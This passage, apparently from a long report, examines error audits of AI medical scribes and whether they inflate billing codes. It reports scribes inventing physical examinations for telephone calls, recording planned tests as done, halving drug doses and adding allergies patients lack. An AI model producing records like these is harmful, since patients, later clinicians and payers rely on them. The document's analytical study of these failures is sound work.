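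The false entries were concentrated in the examinations that mattered least. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the observers could not confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region and 27 of 33 of the ears, nose and throat. The doctors apparently examined the region the patient complained about and let a template fill in the rest. In *The Electronic Medical Record and Fraudulent Billing*, Hoffer (2023) describes sending a patient with sciatica to a neurosurgeon and receiving a note that included normal eye and rectal examinations. The patient remembered the surgeon lifting his legs, tapping his knees and looking at the scan.

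This kind of padding probably harms patients less than you would expect from the totals. Berdahl and colleagues urged payers to stop rewarding it. Medicare stopped doing so for office visits in 2021 and for emergency visits in 2023.

Omissions are harder to blame on billing. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024), from a different team, covers 49 video-recorded visits with real patients at Veterans Affairs clinics. Nearly half the notes contained information that reviewers could not find in the transcript, though the clinician may have seen some of it without mentioning it. When the clinician raised a psychological or social problem, 92% of notes covered it, compared with 45% when the patient raised it. The woman with high blood pressure brought up her sister's death and the wine herself, so a note typed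 by hand could easily have left out both.

### Three scribes and 565 notes

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted errors in notes written by AI scribes, roughly as these teams had done for doctors' notes. They work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, so they stand to gain if buyers decide that scribes need more checking. They kept Composo's commercial products out of the count and released their prompts and findings so that others can repeat the count.

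The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. Fifty-seven were British primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors, 45 were simulated US visits, and 40 were scripts the researchers wrote. One product supplied two notes per consultation, for a total of 565 notes across all three.

A language model then checked every note twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error in each of eleven passes and for anything else in the other. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two LLM judges from different companies compared each of these with the note and the full transcript. The judges were told to reject a proposed error if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. They upheld 618, but many of these described the same mistake in different words, and the researchers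 estimate about 265 distinct errors. At least one upheld error appeared in 177 notes (31.3%).

The rate was 43.4% for the British consultations, 28.3% for the simulated US visits and below 20% for the researchers' own scripts, so a different mix of material would have changed the overall rate. It also ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% between products. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products, because two used audio while the third used a finished transcript.

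The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. Another note replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for period pain with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a third case, a patient with chest pain gave an answer about allergies that was inaudible on the recording. The scribe wrote that the patient was allergic to aspirin, which could lead a later doctor to withhold it during a heart attack.

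Two of the three products also wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. The judges upheld 42 findings of this kind, which covered about 13 distinct errors in ten consultations. The share of telephone calls affected is unknown because the collection doesn't reliably label which consultations were remote.

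Some of the errors might not occur in a clinic. The scribes had no access to a patient record, so when a name was inaudible they sometimes made one up, and they gave one patient the name "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. They also turned "yesterday" into a calendar date based on the day of the test. A scribe connected to the record would normally have the patient's name and the date of the visit. Without these two kinds of error, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

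Two doctors checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones the judges had upheld. One was an author and agreed with 20 of 21 upheld errors; the other had no part in the study and agreed with all 12. But they also considered all 13 rejected errors in the samples genuine, so their agreement is not strong support for the upheld ones. Either the judges were rejecting real errors, or doctors tend to agree with any error that somebody points out to them.

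### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

Fox and colleagues tested how much of their result came from telling the judges to be strict. They gave 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, back to the stricter of the two judge models and changed only the instructions. They had first told the model to reject a possible error wherever it could. This time they told it to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even a minor or arguable one.

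It upheld 79.0% of possible errors, up from 9.3%. The table shows how this changed the share of notes with at least one error.

| Who judged the same 115 notes | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, told to reject | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
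| Stricter model, told to keep anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of the same notes judged faulty can therefore be about a quarter or nearly all, depending on the instruction. Neither figure is the true error rate, because the two instructions set different standards for what counts as an error. A hospital worried about lawsuits or dangerous prescriptions might care most about errors that remain after a determined attempt to excuse them. A doctor who wants to know how much editing to expect would learn more from the higher figure. A published error rate is of little use to either unless the instruction is published with it.

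Vachhani and colleagues (2026), researchers at a documentation company, saw the same effect. In their work, cited by Fox and colleagues, the share of notes flagged fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Such a rule matters for billing because a scribe might turn "a little low" into the codable "hyponatraemia", which a literal reviewer would count as a fabrication and a more generous one as a fair summary.

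Bergman and colleagues (2026), who work for a scribe vendor, had an automated reviewer and unaided clinicians check the same AI notes. The automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the notes, and the clinicians found errors in 6.2%. Since the doctors who were shown errors agreed with nearly all of them, this suggests that clinicians are much better at recognising errors than at finding them.

Requiring stronger proof before counting something as an error lowers the reported error rate, so a vendor can honestly report a low rate and a company that sells evaluation can honestly report a high one. Fox and colleagues deserve some credit for using the strict standard for their headline figure, since the higher figure from the lenient standard would have been better advertising for their business.

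### From errors per sentence to errors per note

Some published error rates are much lower. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who test medical summaries, cites fabrication rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Fifty doctors checked notes that GPT-4, now an old model, had written from consultations. TORTUS, the scribe company behind the study, says the doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences of notes and 49,590 sentences of transcript, covering 18 versions of the set-up.

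They found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and omissions of 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Both numbers sound small, but nobody reads one sentence of a note. Suppose that each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, whatever the other sentences say. The chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one is then

1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ

If one sentence in 68 is fabricated and fabrications occur independently, 26% of 20-sentence notes and 45% of 40-sentence notes would contain at least one. A rate of one sentence in 68 is therefore compatible with a rate of one note in four. In practice errors cluster, because a scribe that mistranscribes a drug's name may repeat the mistake in the history and the plan. If fabrications always came in pairs, only about 14% of the 20-sentence notes would contain any. Fox and colleagues found considerable clustering,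 with no upheld error in more than two-thirds of their notes and 18 in one.

The two percentages also have different denominators, which hides how common omissions were. The omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, the fabrication rate is a share of note sentences, and the transcripts had almost four times as many sentences as the notes. That works out to about 1,700 omissions and 190 fabrications, a ratio of roughly nine to one, whereas comparing the percentages directly gives about two to one. A 20-sentence note would average about 2.6 omissions and 0.3 fabrications.

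These calculations show how a vendor can advertise an error rate below 2% while doctors keep finding mistakes. A hospital can't use them to judge how well its own scribe performs, because many models have since surpassed GPT-4, some of the 18 set-ups were presumably worse than anything a vendor would sell, and not every missing sentence matters.

### Are most errors omissions?

Several audits also found that scribes leave out more than they invent. Biro and colleagues (2025) had junior doctors read scripted visits aloud to two commercial products, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to five products and found that omissions made up 76% of errors. The share was 86% in Kernberg, Gold and Mohan's *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), but they tested a chatbot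 with a one-line instruction rather than a scribe.

Fox and colleagues are the exception, with omissions making up only 23% of upheld errors. Their method explains most of the difference. The judges upheld 24.6% of the possible fabrications but only 6.1% of the possible omissions. They had been told to reject anything debatable, and they could check the transcript for a drug named in the note, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of opinion, so they would usually reject the omission. The researchers examined 40 of the rejected omissions and found that the judges had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. But a busy colleague who looks only at the allergy list may never see an allergy that the scribe mentioned in the history.

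The other audits may be biased in the opposite direction. For Kernberg and colleagues' study, two experts listed everything that each note should contain and scored the notes against that list. Working from a list makes omissions easier to spot, and a longer list will reveal more of them. The results are closer when we count affected notes instead of errors. Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked doctors to assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and 18% had an accidental omission. Fox and colleagues found at least one such omission in 15.4% of the notes they studied. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two teams used very different methods.

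A scribe has to leave out most of what people say, so which omissions count as errors depends on whom the note is for. A patient would count it as an error if the note left out her sister's death. A coder wouldn't need that detail, and the payer might prefer the shorter note. Auditors choose whose needs count when they list the essential facts before scoring, and most such lists reflect what a clinician would want. The 54% to 86% in the audits is best read as the share of errors that were omissions from the clinician's point of view.

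### What the microphone never heard

Some facts are missing from the draft because nobody said them aloud, not because the model omitted them. Most audits can't show how many, because they compare the draft only with a transcript or script and not with what else the clinician knew.

Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, separated the two kinds of omission. They broke the notes that therapists wrote after 45 recorded rehabilitation sessions into 862 statements. Five language models then voted on whether the session transcript supported each statement, and judged that 475 (55%) were unsupported. These included how steadily a patient walked or how much help she needed to stand up, which a therapist sees and has no reason to say aloud.

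The team then had several models draft notes from the transcripts. The best model reproduced 64% of the statements in the therapists' notes that the recording supported and 17% of those it didn't, though the team reports these figures for only three models. On these figures, roughly three-quarters of the statements missing from its drafts were never in the recording, so a better language model would not have recovered them. The model omitted the other quarter even though the recording supported them, but the therapists' notes were selective too, and a draft that differs from one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

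Rehabilitation is an extreme case because so much of the work is physical. The same team also tested simulated general medical visits, where people say most of what ends up in the note, and those drafts recovered 77% to 83% of the clinician's statements. An ordinary office visit probably lies somewhere between the two. In the blood-pressure visit, the doctor explained the sodium result aloud, so omitting it from the draft would be the scribe's failure. But she never said the warning about SSRIs aloud, so the scribe could not have picked it up from the conversation.

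The two kinds of omission need different remedies. Vendors can train a model to include more of what is said. To capture what the audio misses, the doctor has to speak more, type the missing part or let the software use a camera. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Menz and colleagues (2026) in which a scribe with a camera avoided almost all the omissions that an audio-only scribe made when taking a simulated medication history. Patients may feel differently about a camera, though, and a doctor who narrates an examination must be willing to say "your liver feels enlarged" before she has worked out what it means.

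Unspoken findings also distort the count of fabrications. If a doctor listens to a patient's chest in silence and later types "lungs clear", a reviewer with only the transcript will think the examination was made up. This probably explains some of the unverifiable content that Michael Weiner and colleagues found. It can't explain the telephone examinations, because a clinician can't silently examine a patient over the phone. Those examinations are therefore among the clearest fabrications in these studies.

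### Are scribes worse than clinicians?

Unlike Fox and colleagues, Ashok Reddy and colleagues (2026), working for the Veterans Health Administration, had human-written notes for comparison. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated primary-care visits. Thirty raters then scored the notes out of 50 without knowing who or what had written them. The scale had ten parts, including accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness.

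The clinicians scored higher in all five cases, but the margins varied widely. For a patient with acute back pain, they averaged 43.8 points and the scribes 20.3. The gap was much smaller for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8), according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). NEJM Clinician explains that one recording had background noise and in another both people wore masks. The scribes fell further behind in those conditions. If that holds in practice, patients in crowded emergency departments would get worse drafts than patients in quiet offices, but one recording of each kind is weak evidence.

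The comparison somewhat favors the clinicians. They worked from a recording and had only one task, whereas the doctors whom Saul Weiner's actors visited wrote their notes during an ordinary working day, and nine in ten of those notes contained an error. The scribes' notes were also unedited. Taylor Anderson, who led the audit of five products, pointed out to Federal Practitioner that the study did not look at drafts after a clinician had corrected them, although the corrected note is the one that enters the record.

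The scale has problems too. Michael Weiner and colleagues used a version of it on their 49 human-written notes and gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, even though nearly half contained something the reviewers couldn't verify. Fox and colleagues cite a study of emergency notes in which two raters' scores on the scale barely correlated. Averaging over many raters reduces that problem, and a gap of 23 points is too wide to be noise, but a gap of five or six points might be.

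Palm and colleagues (2025), all of whom have ties to the vendor whose scribe they tested, asked reviewers whether each note contained a fabrication. Reviewers reported fabrications in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. The direction of the result is believable because bias from the vendor ties would probably have favoured the scribe. The size of the difference is less believable because it rests on a single yes-or-no question.

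Together, these results suggest that an unedited draft is usually worse than a note a clinician writes with care. But the draft usually replaces a note the same doctor would have typed at seven in the evening after twenty patients, and the results don't show that it is worse than that note.

### Who gains and who is harmed

A wrong date and an allergy left out of the note each add one to an error count, but they hurt different people. The table sorts the main kinds of error by who might benefit and who might be hurt.

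| Error | Who may gain | Who may be hurt |
|---|---|---|
| An examination that never happened | The practice, if it helps to justify the bill | The payer; the patient, if a colleague relies on it; the signing clinician, if someone proves it false |
| A planned test recorded as done | The practice, if it bills for the test | The payer; the patient, who may never have the test |
| A spoken diagnosis left out | The payer, if the bill is lower | The practice; the next clinician; the patient |
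| An allergy or a current medicine left out | Nobody | The patient |
| An allergy the patient doesn't have | Nobody | The patient, who may be refused the best drug |
| Advice to stay off work left out | Anyone disputing her sick pay | The patient |

The table's columns on who gains and who is hurt are almost entirely inferred, the first from the payment rules and the second from how clinicians use notes. Fox and colleagues found errors of every kind in the table, but their consultations involved no real patients and produced no bills, so the study could not measure harm or payment. Of the studies described here, only the one by Saul Weiner's team measured how errors affected billing, and it examined notes that people wrote.

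Under Medicare's current rules, an invented examination doesn't directly raise the level of an office visit. It can still help the practice when a payer asks for the note, by making the visit look more thorough or by supporting a diagnosis that the coder wants to report. If the visit was a telephone call, the invented examination could hurt the practice instead, because an auditor who notices that the doctor couldn't have examined the patient will doubt the rest of the note.

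In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. A coder working from that note could bill the payer for a tracing that hadn't been done. The next doctor might not order one, believing the patient had already had it, and a diagnosis could be missed.

Leaving a diagnosis out of a note would tend to cause undercoding, which costs the practice money. One of the three scribes repeatedly omitted the diagnosis the clinician had given the patient. In one case, it included the advice about gastroenteritis but never recorded that the patient had it. Scribes that leave out a lot could therefore lower some bills even as their additions raise others, and the error counts aren't enough to tell which effect is larger.

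An allergy left out of the note comes closest to harming only the patient. If she later has a reaction, her insurer will pay for the treatment and the doctor may be sued, but the omission harms nobody else at the time the doctor signs the note.

Financial incentives probably affect which errors get corrected. Leaving a penicillin allergy out of a note changes neither the visit level nor the payment, so neither a hospital's documentation specialists nor a payer's auditors have a financial motive to look for the omission. That leaves the signing clinician to catch it, or the patient, if she reads the note.

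## Whether costlier coding reflects better records or inflated ones

A scribe can lower a bill by omitting a diagnosis or raise it by adding one. Most billing data so far suggest that the net effect is to raise bills, but hospitals and insurers disagree about why. Hospitals say that scribes record work doctors have always done, while insurers say that the codes have changed without any change in care.

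If scribes mainly fill gaps in the record, the patients with new codes should have the conditions, their charts should show that someone assessed or treated those conditions, and an independent auditor should uphold most of the codes. The rise in coding should also level off once the gaps are filled. If scribes mainly inflate the record, many of the new codes should be for conditions that nobody assessed or treated, and should fail an audit.

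Insurers often use a simpler test and check whether treatment rises along with the codes. Suppose 8 in every 100 women who give birth at a hospital have anaemia and take iron for it, but the hospital codes only 4 of them. If new software codes all 8, the number of codes doubles while treatment stays the same, because the women were already taking iron. The insurer can tell whether the new codes were right only by checking the women's charts.

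The hospitals' explanation also has a weak point, because it depends on doctors having undercoded more than they overcoded. The inspector general's review of visits from 2010 and Saul Weiner's secret recordings both found that errors tended towards higher visit levels. If that were still true, a perfectly accurate scribe would probably lower the average bill. Both studies used the visit rules that Medicare replaced in 2021, so they don't refute the hospitals. But they are a reason not to assume that a rise in coding only corrects earlier undercoding.

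### Coding followed payment before AI

Hospitals were changing their codes in response to prices decades before language models. The economist Leemore Dafny studied the best-known case in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005). For many conditions, Medicare used to put patients in the higher-paying group if they had a complication or were at least 70. In 1988 it dropped the age rule, which changed the prices of some diagnoses much more than others. Dafny found that hospitals moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, for-profit hospitals most of all. She found little sign that they admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively.

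This is strong evidence because there is no reason patients would have become sicker when Medicare changed its prices. Even so, some of the new codes were probably accurate, since hospitals previously had little reason to record a complication in a 75-year-old whose age already qualified the hospital for the higher payment.

Later research found codes rising without such a sharp change in prices. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association cites Tsugawa and colleagues (2020), who linked growth in stays with complications between 2012 and 2016 to higher payments, but not to sicker patients. The inspector general found that Medicare's highest-severity stays rose by almost 20% between 2014 and 2019 and became shorter on average, which would be odd if the patients were getting sicker. It also found that more than half of these stays qualified for the highest level through a single diagnosis. Trilliant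 Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* cites an estimate that inpatient upcoding brought hospitals an extra $14.6 billion in 2019.

This history makes inflation more plausible, since hospitals inflated codes with human coders and older software. It also makes AI's share of the increase harder to measure, because codes were already rising. A study that only compares bills before and after a hospital buys a scribe will include some of the old trend in its estimate of the scribe's effect.

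### The UCSF study

Holmgren and colleagues dealt with that problem by measuring how each doctor's billing changed after the doctor got access to a scribe, then subtracting the change among doctors without one. They used records of outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), from January 2023 to April 2025. Their visit-level analysis covers 1.2 million visits with 1,565 physicians, of whom 698 adopted one of two commercial scribes. According to UCSF, a gift from Ken and Kathy Hao to its programme for monitoring clinical AI paid for part of the work. UCSF names no vendor or insurer as a funder, though it earns more when its doctors bill more.

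Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week relative to the other doctors and had 0.80 more visits. UCSF gives the increases as 5.8% and 2.8%. Dividing one by the other shows how much more each visit earned:

1.058 ÷ 1.028 ≈ 1.029

So RVUs per visit rose by about 2.9%, and roughly half of the extra billing came from costlier visits and half from additional ones. Holmgren and colleagues also estimated the change per visit directly, at 0.04 RVUs (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07). The percentages imply an average of about 1.1 RVUs per visit, so this is an increase of nearly 4%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 6%. The two estimates differ partly because the direct one left out some visits, such as those where a second person wrote part of the note.

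At Medicare's 2025 prices, 0.04 RVUs is worth about $1.30. If moving up one visit level adds $40 to a bill, moving one visit in thirty up a level would produce the whole effect. A change that small would be hard to notice in any one doctor's billing.

The researchers couldn't tell what the extra $1.30 paid for. They counted all the RVUs billed for a visit. A doctor who isn't typing might have time to inject a painful knee, which raises RVUs just as billing a 99214 instead of a 99213 does. The researchers used data from the electronic record about each visit, such as charges and denials, and did not compare notes with what happened in the room. The increase could therefore reflect more services, fuller coding of the same services, or upcoding. Holmgren and colleagues call for further research to distinguish these explanations.

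They found no rise in denied claims, which UCSF took in its press release as a sign that the notes met payers' standards. The lack of a rise is weak evidence that the codes were right, because payers often don't see the note and may downcode a claim without denying it. The data also end six months before Cigna began its automatic reductions.

The comparison group helps rule out several other explanations. The 2021 change in the visit rules came before the study began and applied to every doctor in it. RVUs followed parallel paths in the two groups before adoption, and the researchers adjusted for the illnesses recorded for each patient over the previous year. That adjustment may hide part of the effect, because if a scribe adds diagnoses to the record, the patients of doctors who use it will look sicker in later data. The main remaining weakness is that doctors volunteered. Doctors who already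 planned to take on more patients or bill more carefully might have been quicker to sign up.

Holmgren and colleagues counted doctors as adopters once they had access, whether or not they used the scribe at a given visit. This keeps doctors' choices about when to switch it on from distorting the result, but it also averages in visits without the scribe, which makes the effect look smaller. In the UCLA trial, doctors used their scribes in only about a third of visits. If that were also true at UCSF, and the scribe affected only the visits it recorded, the increase at those visits would be about three times the reported average.

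RVUs also increased over time after adoption. Doctors may have been learning to use the software, or their coding may have been drifting upwards. The hospitals' explanation predicts that the rise would level off, but the estimates for the later weeks are too imprecise to show whether it did.

### Larger figures with weaker comparisons

Other estimates of the revenue are several times higher. In October 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates health technology, published a report on how to spread valuable medical AI. According to *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026), the institute argues that AI has spread fastest in billing and claims because the health system responds to financial incentives, and that AI will make care more expensive unless payment changes. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative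 Waste* (Pennic, 2026) describes some of the report's evidence on coding. At one health system, level 5 visits rose by 5% and level 4 visits by 7% after it introduced a scribe, and each clinician brought in an average of $1,004 more a month.

Those numbers had already appeared in April in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026). A footnote there gives their source as a document about customers of Suki, a scribe vendor. KLAS Research, a firm that rates health software, wrote the document, and Suki offers it on its website. Critics now quote as a warning numbers that were first used as a selling point. The numbers may be accurate for that one health system, but a vendor has no reason to publicise customers who gained nothing.

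The table converts the main estimates to dollars per clinician per year. The last estimate comes from Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI*.

| Estimate | Extra revenue a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Five academic institutions | about $2,000 | comparison with clinicians without a scribe; Medicare prices |
| UCSF | $3,044 | comparison with doctors without a scribe; Medicare prices |
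| One Suki customer | about $12,000 | change after adoption |
| Ambience Healthcare's customers | $13,000 | vendor's claim |
| Suki's users | $54,000 | vendor's claim, based on 5% more visits |

Private insurers' higher prices explain some of the gap. But the two studies with a comparison group also found the smallest gains, as you would expect if the other studies' gains include growth that would have happened anyway. Fierce Healthcare reports that billing increased at two health systems, MultiCare and Ochsner, while others saw no effect.

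Dai and colleagues collected similar reports from vendors and health systems. At Riverside Health in Virginia, RVUs for physicians' work rose 11%, and diagnoses per visit that count towards risk adjustment rose 14%. At Texas Oncology, recorded diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Diagnoses per visit measure coding more directly than revenue does, since seeing more patients doesn't raise them. But cancer patients often have four conditions, and the count can't show whether the additional diagnosis was real.

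In Advisory Board (2026), Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson institute, says that investors, insurers and providers agree in private that scribes are increasing coding intensity ("One hundred percent"). Her account is useful because providers have little reason to admit this, but it addresses only whether coding is rising, which few people dispute. The April report is more cautious about the data than her remark. It says that claims arrive too slowly to show the full effect, and it relies partly on what insurers described at a private workshop.

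### Six health systems that announced a scribe

Trilliant Health, a data company, analyzed insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting scribes. The company published the study itself and mentions no outside funder. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at levels 4 and 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by roughly 13 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, 80% of new patients' visits were billed at these levels by 2024.

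The study has no comparison group, but another Trilliant analysis provides a rough one. In US physician offices generally, the share of visits billed as 99214 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. At that pace, the rise over six years would be nearly 8 points. Three of the six health systems had increases of about that size for established patients, and the largest was 11.8 points. The measures differ a little, because the figures for the six systems include 99215, but most of the increase at those systems seems to be part of a national rise.

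The 2021 rule change is an obvious reason, because once the length of the history and examination stopped counting, many visits could move up a level without any change in the care or the note. Trilliant acknowledges the change but does not separate out its effect. It also does not match each system's billing to the date its doctors started using a scribe. Most of the period came before scribes built on language models were common.

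Trilliant also compared 2021 with 2024, a period entirely under the new rules. The share of established patients' visits coded as high-level rose in every category of diagnosis, from 63.1% to 72.6% for mental disorders but only from 39.7% to 41.8% for skin disease. This comparison is better evidence, though doctors may have taken several years to learn what the new rules allowed. The data are consistent with Trilliant's preferred explanation, fuller documentation, but also with widespread small exaggerations or with scribes having no effect.

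### The insurers' billions

The largest estimates come from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose members pay the bills. In March 2026, its *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs* estimated the cost at about $2.3 billion. Blue Health Intelligence, a data company, did the analysis. Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026) calls the company an independent licensee of Blue Cross Blue Shield, but BenefitsPRO (2026) reports that the company prepared the analysis for the association.

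The $2.3 billion consists of $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. In its announcement, the association says only that this spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding, whereas HFMA (2026) reported that AI "drove" it. The research brief behind the announcement covers only hospital stays and does not include the $2.3 billion figure, so it does not explain the outpatient estimate, which makes up more than 70% of the total.

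The brief estimates how much coding added to the cost of hospital stays, using claims from April 2022 to March 2025 from plans with about 62 million members. It calculates what the final year's stays would have cost if the share coded as complex had stayed at its first-year level, and attributes the difference to coding. On this basis, coding accounted for about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024. The calculation removes the effect of higher prices, but it counts any real increase in illness as coding.

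The analysts then looked at the hospitals where complex stays had grown fastest. In the top tenth, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. About two-thirds of the top group's increase brought it level with the others. The remaining third is harder to explain as catching up, although some of the group's growth may be due to chance, since selecting hospitals for fast growth tends to pick up chance increases.

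The brief doesn't identify which hospitals used AI. It lists vendor press releases that name customers, but it doesn't compare those customers with other hospitals. The timing doesn't fit AI especially well either, because the fast-growing group had gained 7.4 of its 13 points by the end of 2023, and the brief dates the more significant use of AI to 2024 and 2025.

Its evidence on anaemia after childbirth is more specific. At the hospitals where the share of maternity stays with this code tripled, the share with a transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. Sicker patients probably don't explain the jump, because new mothers at one group of hospitals wouldn't suddenly start bleeding more. But transfusions are a poor measure of whether the diagnosis was right, because even at hospitals where coding barely changed, about 8% of maternity stays had the diagnosis and only 1.1% had a transfusion.

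A hospital could also produce the same sudden rise without AI, by having its documentation specialists start reviewing maternity charts. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* notes that not all hospitals' specialists review these charts, and that those who do often add this diagnosis, especially after caesareans.

The strongest evidence of inflation is the Blue Cross plan's audit of one outlying hospital system, which upheld fewer than 20% of the anaemia cases it checked. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of the system's maternity stays coded for anaemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5%. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 5% of maternity stays truly involved anaemia, so most of the increase was false. However, the insurer chose the criteria and did not report auditing an ordinary hospital for comparison. Other hospitals code about 8% of maternity stays for anaemia, and strict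 criteria might have rejected many of their cases too. Neither the audit nor the brief establishes whether AI suggested the codes.

The association's second estimate, from September 2026, was $942 million. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that it covers hospital stays in 2024 and 2025, with 2023 as the baseline. Secondary diagnoses account for $653 million, or about 70%. The association's member companies cover more than 100 million people, so the total is less than $5 a year per person. It is still larger than the $663 million in the March announcement, which was supposed to cover the whole country. The two estimates use different periods and baselines, so adding them together would not give a valid total.

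The September analysis looked closely at major bowel surgery, where diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33% and diagnoses of a partial blockage of the intestine by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025. The association's point about single laboratory values fits excess acid, which shows up in a blood test. But doctors generally diagnose a blockage from symptoms and scans, and those diagnoses rose more. Software that reads whole charts could have found both conditions.

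Bot Mutiny quotes Luke Chalker, a senior vice-president at the association, conceding that "multiple factors contribute to coding intensity". It also quotes Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, who thinks many of the new diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, while others "clinically just don't really matter". Diagnoses that don't matter clinically, which would include the pneumonia patient's low sodium, don't fit either side's account.

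Neither estimate measures what scribes cost. The association counts both scribes and software that scans finished charts for missed diagnoses, and the second kind can raise a bill even if the doctor typed the whole note. The March brief cites a case study in which the vendor SmarterDx says its chart-reading software found McLaren Health Care $11.3 million a year. If a hospital bought both products in the same year, claims data alone could not show how much of the rise in coding came from each.

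### What would settle it

While this question remains unsettled, health plans already rank the extra billing from AI tools among their top cost pressures in PwC's cost forecast for 2027, according to Digital Health Insights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026).

The most direct test would link bills to recordings. Independent coders would listen to a random sample of visits, look at the test results the doctor had, and assign codes without seeing the note or the claim. Suppose they judged that 50 of 100 visits deserved level 4. If doctors billed 45 at that level without a scribe and 50 with one, the scribe probably corrected undercoding. If they billed 58 with the scribe, it replaced undercoding with upcoding. Level 4 billing would rise in both cases, so researchers would need the recordings to distinguish them. The coders would also need to report errors in each direction,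 because visits billed too high and too low can cancel out in the total.

Trilliant Health argues that insurers could already do this, since scribes create a digital record of every visit. Because some vendors delete the audio, a health system might have to keep a sample and get patients' consent. Dai and colleagues want random audits that compare audio with signed notes to check for what they call "chart-stuffing". Such audits would catch invented findings, but showing whether scribes had changed anything would also require recordings of visits where the doctor wrote the note unaided.

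Random assignment would provide that comparison and avoid the bias that comes from studying volunteers. The UCLA and Wisconsin trials show that health systems are willing to randomise scribes, but Wisconsin's coders checked only whether notes matched the bills. A better trial would assign whole clinics, because doctors who work together share templates and coders. It would record visits in both groups and have coders judge the recordings without knowing which clinics had the scribe. It would need to run for more than a year to see whether coding levels off. If the true effect is only about 3% per visit, it would also need far more clinicians than Wisconsin's 66.

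The University of Minnesota's national study could answer part of the question sooner. It compares clinicians' Medicare claims before and after their health systems adopted scribes, as McDill explains. The NIHCM Foundation is supporting it, and the researchers planned to finish in December 2026. Claims list each service separately, so researchers can distinguish a knee injection from a higher visit level, which was impossible with UCSF's RVU totals. They also plan to measure how much of any extra spending comes from additional visits and how much from more intensive coding. But a claim for a 99214 looks the same whether or not the visit justified that code, so hospitals and insurers could still explain even a precise national estimate differently.

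## What the models and their buyers reward

Claims data can show that bills rose after a clinic bought an AI scribe, but not why the scribe used one wording rather than another. If a doctor says that a patient's sodium is "a little low", a language model could write "sodium 133", "hyponatraemia" or nothing. Reward specification, the choice of what to score during training, largely determines which of these the model is most likely to write.

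Vendors usually start with a general model already trained on huge amounts of text. They can steer it with written instructions, such as "list each problem with its status". They can also change the model itself using the methods in the table.

| Method | What the model learns from | Whose judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | past visits paired with finished notes or codes | the clinicians and coders who wrote them, under the payment rules of the time |
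| Edits and ratings | how clinicians changed or rated earlier drafts | the clinicians who bother to respond, and the vendor's staff, who decide which responses to use |
| Reinforcement learning | scores for drafts the model writes itself | whoever designs the grader and sets the right answers |

### Copying finished notes

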